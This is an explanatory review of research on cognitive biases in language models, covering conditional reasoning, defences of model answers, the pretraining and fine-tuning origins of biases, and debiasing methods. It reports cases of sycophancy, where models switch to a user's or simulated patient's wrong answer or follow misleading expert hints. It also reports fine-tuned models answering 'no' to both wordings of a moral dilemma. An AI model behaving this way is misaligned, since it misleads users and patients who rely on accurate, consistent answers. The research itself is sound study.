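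Suppose a father tells his daughter, "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you." In elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so he would keep his word even if he paid her without her mowing the lawn. But if he meant to pay her anyway, he would have little reason to mention the lawn. His daughter assumes that he has named every condition that matters, so she also hears "only if you mow the lawn."

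"If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" works differently, because nobody's hunger puts a pizza in an oven. The listener takes the pizza to be there in any case, and the first half of the sentence to explain why the speaker is mentioning it. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional, after a well-known example about biscuits on a sideboard. The three readings differ when the "if" part is false:

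| Reading | What the sentence amounts to | The "if" part is false. Is the rest true? |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | not *p*, or *q* | It could be either |
| "Only if" | *p* and *q* are both true or both false | No |
| Biscuit | *q*, whether or not *p* | Yes |

Morosi and colleagues used this difference to compare people with models. They analysed answers from 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish, and tested 25 models in all four languages in October and November 2025. In the critical condition, the "if" part was false. In one item, the lawn had not been mowed and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The question was whether, based on what Mary said, it was true that Paul got the money. In another item, John wasn't hungry, and the question was whether there was pizza in the oven.

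People said "no" to questions like the one about Paul more than 88% of the time on average, and "yes" to questions like the one about the pizza 57% of the time. The models did as well as people when the "if" part was true, but much worse in the critical condition, where the researchers estimated that a model's odds of giving the expected answer were about 33 times lower than a person's. Llama 3.3 70B gave the expected answer in 97% of the lawn-type items but only 17% of the pizza-type ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 11% and 3%.

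Twelve of the 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept closely to the literal meaning. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, read every conditional as "only if". They scored well on the lawn example as a result, but the same reading led them to deny that there was a pizza. The other five did neither. Models trained to reason did no better overall than the rest.

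"Correct" in this study means the reading that the researchers predicted people would choose. A model that said nobody can tell whether Paul got his money would be right about the literal meaning but would be marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably gave many answers like this, because always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would have scored well on one kind of item. A perfect score on the pizza items would not be especially human either, since people missed the expected answer 43% of the time. But people saw the same prompts as the models, so the models did read the sentences differently. Someone who wants help understanding a message from a relative needs the human reading, and the question of which reading to use also comes up with legal texts.

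Models come closer to people on another kind of conditional. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) examines the sentence "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". Formal theories of meaning predict that the speaker takes for granted only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets, but people simply infer that he's married. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, which sums up the evidence on such sentences, says the 2026 paper reports that models broadly agree with people, but through shallow pattern matching. Models may have learned to associate the words "his wife" with having a wife, without inferring what the speaker meant.

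### A defence of the models

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that some of the biases researchers have reported in models are not biases. He counts an answer as biased only if the same answer from a person would violate a standard that really applies. He takes arguments that philosophers and psychologists have used to defend human reasoning and applies them to three findings about models.

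His first case is Wason's card task, in which DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla often chose a logically useless card. If the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, the useless card is the 3. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that choosing it can be sensible, because people want to know whether Ds and 3s go together in general and pick the cards they will learn the most from.

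To see how this works, suppose that one card in ten has a D and one in five has a 3. There are two equally likely hypotheses: either every D has a 3 behind it, or letters and numbers are unrelated. Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *P* log₂ *P*,

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. It starts at 1 bit here and falls to 0 when the question is settled. The last column shows the average reduction from turning over each card.

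| Card | Look for | Chance if every D has a 3 | Chance if unrelated | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | a 3 | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| 3 | a D | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| 7 | a D | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| F | a 3 | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

The 7 could refute the rule, but it probably has no D behind it whether or not the rule is true, so turning it over usually provides little evidence. The D and the 3 are the best pair to turn over, and people tend to choose them. Thorstad concludes that anyone who accepts this defence of people should extend it to models.

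One objection to Oaksford and Chater's defence is that Wason asked about four particular cards, and nothing behind the 3 can break the rule. The more damaging objection is that Chinchilla and the other models Lampinen and colleagues tested included the F in their answers more often than people did, and on Oaksford and Chater's account the F is the least useful card. The defence may therefore justify people's choices but leave many of the models' errors unexplained, although how many depends partly on the scoring.

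Thorstad's second case involves the availability heuristic. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of pairs of drugs into five categories, including "no interaction". They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model would choose each category 20% of the time. GPT-3 chose "no interaction" far more often. Lin and Ng called this availability bias.

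Thorstad answers that 85.2% of the cases in the collection belonged to the "no interaction" category. A reasoner who knows only this should expect that answer rather than guess evenly among the five categories. The even split is also arbitrary, because if Lin and Ng had merged the other four categories into one, an unbiased model by their standard would have chosen "no interaction" half the time.

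He is right about the 20%, but GPT-3 didn't follow the frequencies in its training examples closely. Lin and Ng's scores imply that it chose "no interaction" 46% of the time after 10 examples, 98% after 100, 60% after 1,000 and 72% after all 25,296. Unless the first hundred examples were unusually one-sided, a careful reasoner wouldn't overshoot the true share and then fall well below it. A test for a harmful bias would use real descriptions and check whether the model still said "no interaction" when the text clearly described an interaction.

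The third case is anchoring in programming. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt gave OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen programming problems, each with a description of the task and examples of correct results. Before each problem, they inserted the beginning of a correct solution followed by wrong lines, such as lines that printed a value instead of returning it. The models solved fewer problems and often copied the wrong lines.

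According to Thorstad, the inserted code was relevant, and programmers seldom include misleading code in their requests, so the models had reason to trust it. He compares the code to the asking price of a house, which can properly influence a buyer's offer. He considers anchoring a bias only if someone gives the anchor more weight than it deserves, and he says that Jones and Steinhardt didn't try to show that the models gave the code too much weight.

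Their results come closer to showing it than he acknowledges. The models still had the description and the examples, which together were enough to tell that the inserted lines were wrong. A person who copied the lines anyway would be trusting a hint over much better evidence.

The same defence might apply to some of the anchoring in management scenarios and estimates, since people usually mention a number for a reason. Tversky and Kahneman ruled it out in their experiment by having participants spin a wheel before estimating how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates still moved towards the number on the wheel. If a prompt makes clear that a number is random and the model's estimate still moves towards it, trust in the speaker can't justify the shift.

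Thorstad also argues that an odd answer is more likely to be reasonable when two very different kinds of reasoner give it. This argument would be stronger if the models had not learned from human writing. In a summary of his argument, he concedes that a 2023 study found good evidence of framing effects in models, and that these effects are undesirable.

### The ace and the queen again

The card problem that misled about 90% of people lies close to the boundary between bad reasoning and ordinary interpretation. A hand has an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack, and it has an ace, so people conclude that it has a queen. Reading "or" as "one or the other but not both" doesn't rescue this conclusion, but a listener might take each option as a complete list of the relevant cards:

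(ace and queen, no king, no jack) or (king and jack, no ace, no queen).

An ace now rules out the second option, so there must be a queen. The table shows the number of possible hands, considering only these four kinds of card.

| Reading of the first statement | Possible hands with an ace | How many have a queen |
|---|---|---|
| Either option, or both | 5 | 4 |
| One option but not both | 4 | 3 |
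| Each option is a complete list | 1 | 1 |

The complete-list reading has the same source as the conclusion about Yolanda's eggs. A speaker who knew that the hand might hold an ace along with the king and jack could have said so. Bade, Picat and colleagues (2022) note in *Alternatives and attention in language and reasoning* that most modern theories of enrichment predict this reading for statements of a similar form. People who read the statement this way are reasoning validly from what they understood, so for them the human answer and the valid answer are the same.

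Enrichment doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people still make the error when no known theory of enrichment would justify the conclusion. When told that some pilot writes poems and that John is a pilot, around 35% of people accept that John writes poems, well above the rate for ordinary invalid arguments. About 85% make the comparable error in problems like the one about the ace and queen. Bade and colleagues take the gap as a sign that two processes contribute to the card error and only one contributes to the error about John.

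Chung, Bade and colleagues (2022), in *Question-answer dynamics in deductive fallacies without language*, removed the words. They showed about 400 people animations of water running through pipes with hidden gates. In one version, the water stopped, which meant that either both upper gates had closed or the lower one had. The animation then revealed that the upper left gate was closed. 42% of participants said the upper right gate was guaranteed to be closed too, although the lower gate could have stopped the water by itself. With a different arrangement of pipes, 19% made the equivalent error. Nobody was speaking, so participants had no speaker's meaning to recover. Still, the drop from 85% doesn't measure the effect of enrichment exactly, because moving pictures may be easier or harder to follow than sentences.

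A memory task provides further evidence. Enriching a sentence takes effort, and people who have to remember something else at the same time tend to read more literally. In *Reasoning with linguistic alternatives under cognitive load*, Picat and Mascarenhas (2022) predict, for several kinds of problem, that this extra load should reduce errors that come from enrichment but not other errors. Chung and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Picat found a reduction only in the errors that enrichment could explain, though it was very mild.

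In the Linda problem, people usually judge "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" to be more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". If the shorter statement comes after the longer one, a listener may take it to mean that Linda is a bank teller who isn't active in the movement. Under that interpretation, the usual answer is consistent with probability theory. When Tversky and Kahneman blocked that interpretation, fewer people gave the usual answer, but the error didn't disappear.

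Probability alone doesn't justify the card error. Four of the five hands in the table have a queen, so people might mean only that a queen is likely. But they also favour the queen in a simpler problem, where the first premise is that there is an ace and a queen, or else a king, and the second is that there is an ace. Three hands fit: ace and queen, ace and king, or all three cards. If these are equally likely, a queen and a king are equally probable, yet people conclude that there is a queen and don't conclude that there is a king. Bade and colleagues point out that an account based only on the probability of the conclusion can't explain this preference.

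So the conclusion about the queen is an error on one reading and valid on another, and both bad reasoning and enrichment seem to contribute to its popularity. The evidence doesn't show how many of the 90% do each, and the same person may do some of both.

### Finding out which reading a model used

A model that concludes "queen" has given the typical human answer, but it may have either read more into the statement than its literal meaning or reasoned badly. One could test a model or a person by asking, in a separate conversation, whether a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen would fit the first statement. If the answer is no, the respondent is reading the options as complete lists and the conclusion follows. If the answer is yes but the respondent still concludes that there is a queen, the two answers contradict each other.

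Another approach is to change the reading and see whether the conclusion changes too. Researchers could specify in the problem that each option may leave out some of the cards in the hand. A model that had only enriched the statement should then stop concluding that there is a queen. Bade, Chung and colleagues have shown that feedback can shift people's reading. They trained participants to take simple "or" sentences either literally or in the enriched sense, and the habit carried over to unfamiliar sentences such as "She liked the spinach and the eggs, or she liked the potatoes". If the same training also changed how often people made the card error, that would show how much of the error depends on interpretation.

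Enrichment can't justify the wrong answer to the problem about John and the poems, so that problem can help show whether interpretation explains a model's card error. It probably does if the model makes the card error but not the error about John. If the model makes both, at least one of them needs a different explanation.

In the test of 38 models by Richardson and colleagues, software judged every conclusion by the literal meaning of the premises. Some of the conclusions it counted as fallacies may be valid if the premises are read as a speaker would normally mean them, but others are not. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's conclusion that moon 2 is visible doesn't follow even if "or" means that exactly one of moon 2 and asteroid B is visible. Checking all 383 problems in this way would show how many of the human-like errors are still errors under such readings.

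## Where the biases come from: pretraining, fine-tuning and imitation

Like people, many models tend to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. Some departures from logic are part of ordinary understanding, but this one is a mistake. It might come from pretraining or later training. The source matters to anyone who wants to remove or use the bias, because developers can repeat fine-tuning fairly cheaply but can seldom afford to pretrain a model again.

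Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace cognitive biases in models to three causes: the pretraining text, the architecture of the models, and the biases of human raters. Chance is a fourth candidate, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Each cause predicts something different:

| Possible cause | How it would work | What one would expect to see |
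|---|---|---|
| Human errors in the text | The model learns to continue text as people do, including their mistakes | The bias is present after pretraining and survives different kinds of fine-tuning |
| Human ratings | Raters reward answers that share their own biases | The bias appears or grows in fine-tuning, and models with the same ratings resemble each other |
| Architecture | The design favours some answers whatever the text | Models of the same design share the bias even if they learned from different text |
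| Chance | Random choices in training push the model one way or another | Repeating the same training produces different biases |

Architecture could explain some effects of order. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, so the first premise of an argument can affect how they process the second, but not the reverse. It is harder to see why this would make them favour believable conclusions.

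There is evidence that ratings can carry a bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Developers usually train a separate "reward model" to predict ratings, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that such models also keep some leanings of the pretrained models they are built from. These findings concern harm and values, so they don't show that raters pass on anchoring or belief bias.

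### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for belief bias and two biases in making choices, before and after fine-tuning. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, and its models are long out of date.

The certainty effect is the tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities in the first by four, which under expected utility theory should not change which option a person prefers. The decoy effect occurs when adding an option that hardly anyone wants changes how people choose between the others. A shopper undecided between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one becomes more likely to buy the better one if the shop also offers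 a third phone that is worse than the better one and costs even more.

For the two choice biases, the score was the share of answers that gave the favoured option when the trigger was present, minus the share that did when it was absent. For belief bias, the score was the gain in accuracy when believability matched the right answer, compared with arguments made of invented words. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction.

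| | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned (davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base model | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, fine-tuned (Flan-T5) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base model | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose with fine-tuning, although the rise in T5's certainty effect could be due to chance. Results for the decoy effect were mixed.

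Fine-tuning may have appeared to create the biases because the base models couldn't make sense of the questions well enough to show them. On the decoy questions, the GPT-3 base model nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. Itzhak and colleagues also gave the base models a few examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to show them the format. Base Mistral's score for the certainty effect then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's score in the main test. The other base models' scores stayed low. Mistral may therefore have acquired the certainty effect in pretraining, and fine-tuning may have taught it to answer questions in a way that revealed the effect. The researchers left the origin of the biases open.

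### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the causes of these biases. They used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B, because the fine-tuning data for both were public. OLMo's data came from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's from Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They measured 32 biases, a few of which, such as stereotyping, are closer to prejudice than to reasoning bias. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant that the model was biased in the same direction as humans.

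The first step measured the effect of chance. The researchers fine-tuned each model three times on its own data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Some bias scores changed a great deal between runs. For example, OLMo's scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between runs than scores on a test of general knowledge did. A difference in bias between two models that were each fine-tuned only once could therefore be due to chance. When averaged over the three runs, the bias scores correlated moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned model (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

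In the second step, the researchers swapped the datasets, fine-tuning OLMo on T5's data and T5 on OLMo's, again with three seeds each. If the biases come from the fine-tuning data, models that share those data should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, the OLMo models should have similar scores whichever data they were fine-tuned on, and so should the T5 models. The table shows average scores for four of the 32 biases.

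| | OLMo, Tulu-2 data | OLMo, Flan data | T5, Tulu-2 data | T5, Flan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first three biases depend mainly on the pretrained model, and changing the fine-tuning data makes little difference. Loss aversion depends mainly on the fine-tuning data. It is positive in both models after training on Tulu-2 and slightly negative in both after training on Flan.

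To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretraining were 1.183 apart on average and models with different pretraining were 1.327 apart, so sharing pretraining brought them 11% closer. Sharing fine-tuning data brought them only 4% closer (1.235 against 1.282). The researchers also calculated a silhouette score, which is the average over all models of

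*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its average distance from the other group. A score of 1 would mean two tight, well-separated groups, and 0 would mean no grouping. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Only the score for pretraining was statistically significant. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but even the groups it produced overlapped heavily.

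Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with scores of 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for fine-tuning data. This adds only a little support, because there are ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the division by pretraining would score highest by chance one time in ten.

The experiment may also understate what fine-tuning can do. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, using 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Google's Flan-T5, which had the full training, scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments and 0.86 on status quo bias, while the lighter version averaged 0.10 and 0.19.

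"Pretraining" here includes a model's size and architecture as well as its training text. T5 is larger than OLMo and has a different architecture, including an encoder that can use later words when processing earlier ones. The swap therefore can't separate the effect of the text from the effects of these other differences. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, which suggests the text is responsible, but that comparison used only six models.

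### Do base models already have the biases?

OLMo and T5 showed little certainty effect or belief bias before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues explain how pretraining could still be the main source by assuming that it leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. They didn't measure this latent bias directly.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as the user saying that the answer is C, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one. In four of five model families, the base model did this no more than 4% as often as the fine-tuned model. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% in the first stage of fine-tuning. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model switched more often than the fine-tuned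 one, possibly because its pretraining text included material written by fine-tuned models.

The researchers also checked whether the base models' internal states distinguished the questions on which the fine-tuned models would give in. They found only a weak trace of this distinction in the four families, clearest for explicit user suggestions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to do more than reveal an existing tendency toward these biases. This doesn't contradict the swap experiment, because pretraining could still influence which biases a model acquires in fine-tuning.

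On the other hand, base models are better at predicting people's responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured the probability that models gave to each response made by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models beat their fine-tuned versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small but grew in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the average gap between base models and those fine-tuned to follow instructions rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

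Fine-tuning can strengthen a human-like bias and still make a model worse at predicting people. Suppose 60% of people take a sure $3,000 over the gamble. A base model that gives this choice a 55% probability nearly matches the human rate. A fine-tuned model that always takes the sure $3,000 has a stronger bias than people and wrongly predicts the choices of the 40% who gamble. This can't fully explain the results, however, because Binz and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models' most likely answers also matched people's less often than the base models' did.

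### A model that learned only arithmetic

A bias can come from pretraining without being copied from human errors. According to the erotetic theory, a model could learn fallacies from correct reasoning. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested a similar idea about decisions. They trained a tiny model on a million computer-generated equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, instead of human writing. They chose these equations because working out the expected value of a gamble requires this kind of multiplication.

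They then gave the model gambles written as sums and used its internal states to predict what people had chosen. In a collection of about 13,000 problems, the states accounted for 70.8% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 21.0% for the same model without training and 61.4% for one trained on equations about half of which had the wrong sign in the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may depart from expected value largely because they miscalculate, and that a model learning the same sums could make similar errors.

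This shows that a model can contain information that predicts human choices without being trained on human writing. But the model didn't choose between the gambles itself, so the experiment doesn't show that it would make human-like mistakes unaided.

### Copying what people reportedly do

How a model uses reports of human error may also matter more than how much human error is in the text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In half of the sessions, the prompt included a report that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with three similar examples. In the other half, the currencies were swapped. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

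The models tended to favour the currency that people reportedly preferred. When the sure amount was 10, they followed this preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure amount when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other. When the sure amount was 5, they still did so in 17.0% of sessions, even though following people's preference halved the expected payoff.

A preference for the popular currency might be sensible, since people could have an unstated reason for choosing it. In a second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore used choices that gave no evidence of a preference between currencies, like choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Someone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choice. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every session that people preferred Tenits.

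This inference is more reasonable than it looks. The prompt also included the remark that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, and a reader who assumes the examples illustrate this will take them as signs of a preference for Tenits. That would be pragmatic enrichment, and a fairer test would leave the remark out.

The remaining studies measured loss aversion by *λ*, the gain required per dollar at risk. The researchers described a made-up experiment in which people were either loss-averse or unusually willing to gamble. Qwen's average *λ* was 1.74 with the loss-averse description and about 0.93 with the other. The stated number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

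Finally, the models read the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion, then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets. One review describes loss aversion as a bias and puts people's average *λ* at 1.96. Another puts it at 1.07. GPT-4o had a *λ* of 1.79 after reading the first abstract, 1.04 after reading the second, and 1.09 when it read nothing. Qwen's results followed the same order, but the differences were much smaller. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its *λ* was 1.52 after the review with the higher human average and 1.08 after the one with the lower.

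Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. Given only a report of how people treat losses, a model might reasonably answer as those people would.

More importantly, these experiments changed only the prompt, not the training. They show that a trained model can adopt a bias from a description of it, even when the description calls it a bias. This makes it plausible that papers in the pretraining data have a similar effect, but doesn't establish it, because a model may respond very differently to a text in its prompt than to one of the billions it was trained on. Testing this would require pretraining two copies of a model, one with the papers and one without, and comparing their choices. The experiments also don't show where the tendency to imitate comes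 from. It could come from pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing a text consistently with what came before, or from fine-tuning, which rewards it for acting on what the user supplies.

### Why retraining may not remove a bias

If a tendency comes from pretraining, later training may change how it shows without removing it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, provide some evidence from a simpler habit that isn't a cognitive bias. Asked to choose a random popular butterfly, a model may say "monarch" every time. The researchers called such a favourite deep if the model usually still chose it when asked in other ways, such as which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't.

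Researchers tested Olmo 3 7B on 4,442 questions after each stage of its training. Deep favourites, which persisted when the wording changed, rose only from 9.8% of questions after pretraining to 12.6% at the end. Shallow favourites, which depended on the wording, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%, so later training mostly added favourites of this kind.

The researchers then took the model produced by the first stage of fine-tuning and trained it further on varied answers. Deep favourites fell from 10.8% to 6.3% of questions and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep favourites are harder to remove because they fell by fewer percentage points, but both fell by about 41% in proportion. Instructing the model to vary its answers, without further training, removed 15% of the deep favourites and 23% of the shallow ones. So further training can reduce favourites that come from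 pretraining, but an instruction in the prompt may mostly affect shallow ones.

Cognitive biases can also persist without showing in a model's answers. When Qwen models reasoned in writing, for example, belief bias nearly vanished, but "valid" and "plausible" still overlapped inside the models. Base Mistral seemed to have no certainty effect until researchers showed it a few questions about things like shirts. A bias score near zero after retraining may therefore mean that the bias is gone, or only that the test no longer brings it out.

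## Removing the biases: reasons, methods and costs

Developers and users can reduce a model's biases in several ways, but most of these methods have drawbacks, so it matters how much harm the biases do. Much of the evidence comes from medicine and moral advice.

A patient considering lung cancer surgery should get the same advice whether the doctor quotes the survival rate or the death rate. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested models for this bias and nine others, using pairs of medical cases that presented the same facts differently. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer each case in the role of 500 imaginary clinicians. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, 75% of the answers recommended surgery when the case gave survival figures, but only 12% did when it gave death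 figures. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier research on physicians.

The order of the facts also affected GPT-4's diagnoses. It always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possibility when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the case began with a history of chronic lung disease. Playing the part of clinicians may have made GPT-4 more likely to copy their biases. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which like GPT-4 is long out of date, showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and its answers sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

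A model can also pick up a bias from the person it talks to. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 exam questions for US doctors into conversations between a simulated patient and each of six models. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the three wrong answers and stressed whatever seemed to support it, without hiding the other facts. After three rounds, the model had to choose one of the four answers.

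GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64% with unbiased patients to 25% with biased ones, which is no better than guessing. Judging by the published figures, it gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61% of the biased consultations. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The simulated patients never wavered, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that most real patients are less extreme. In *AgentClinic*, another set of simulated consultations, patients' cognitive biases lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 52% to 48%.

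Misleading hints can do more damage when a question includes an image. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of ten models on 400 exam-style questions with four options each. A confident, expert-sounding hint cut average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions, and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images. Guessing would have scored about 25%, well above that last figure, so the models must have been following the hints. Trusting an expert is often reasonable, but a model should not do so when the scan shows that the expert is wrong.

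### Contradictory moral advice

Many people think it is worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared 285 Americans with several models on 22 dilemmas, then ran two further comparisons with 474 and 491 people. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

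The models also had a bias that people lacked. If your roommate has a serious problem while you're on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on the call. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in dilemmas adapted from an online forum, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings. For the four models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

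The case for removing this yes–no bias is stronger than the case for removing omission bias. Some moral philosophers defend the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, but no moral view implies that someone should both leave the call and stay on it. Removing the yes–no bias would also make a model both more consistent and more human-like, because people barely show it.

The size of such effects may depend on how researchers present the options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". It is also unclear how much biased advice affects what people do. Maier told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that the team hadn't studied how users react to the advice.

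### Warning the model

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) test AwaRe, a method taken from research on online workers. It adds a reminder that names the bias, such as a request to answer "while being aware of order bias". They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose the better of two texts and measured six biases, such as favouring the text that came first or the one that most people supposedly preferred. They report that the reminder reduced these biases.

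To warn a model about a specific bias, the user has to know which one to name. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, instead gave an OpenAI model a general warning to keep cognitive biases and other pitfalls in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and no bias disappeared. The longer answers could do harm by making the advice look more careful than it was.

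The same kind of instruction can also reduce one bias and make another worse. *CogBias* tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. Without debiasing instructions, the models picked the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The instructions greatly reduced this bias.

On questions about judgement, *CogBias* measured how often a model gave the same answer with a bias trigger as without it. Instructions raised this share from 18% to 24% for framing but lowered it from 43% to 22% for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards.

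Zuo and colleagues tried three instructions on biased consultations. Telling the models to look out for the patient's biases changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points, and telling them to separate facts from opinions step by step changed it by between −7.0 and +2.5. Only the third instruction, which told them to consider every relevant medical aspect and didn't mention bias, helped all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. It may have made the models better at diagnosis in general, which can't be ruled out because the published results for these prompts cover only biased patients.

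### Rewriting the question

A model can also try to remove a misleading cue before it answers. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, BiasBuster, with a set of 13,465 prompts. The model rewrites a prompt to take out whatever might bias it. In the surgery case, for example, it might replace "a 10% death rate" with "of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die". Echterhoff and colleagues report that this reduced biased answers without hand-written examples for each bias.

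Rewriting is harder when the misleading part might also be informative. A patient who insists that her chest pain is only indigestion could be wrong, but she might also have had the same pain after many heavy meals. The model may lose a useful clue if it deletes her opinion, but may still be swayed if it doesn't.

The radiology researchers tried a related method, telling models to find and disregard misleading hints before answering. RSNA reports that this raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 points on questions with images. Showing the models one example of a hint that led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 and 24.9 points, respectively. Neither method restored accuracy to its level without the hints.

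### Handing the decision to another system

For logic problems, a model can translate the argument into formulas and have a theorem prover check whether it is valid, as one SemEval entry did. The translation may leave out relevant facts, such as Stockholm being in Sweden. Most medical and moral decisions also have no agreed set of premises to translate.

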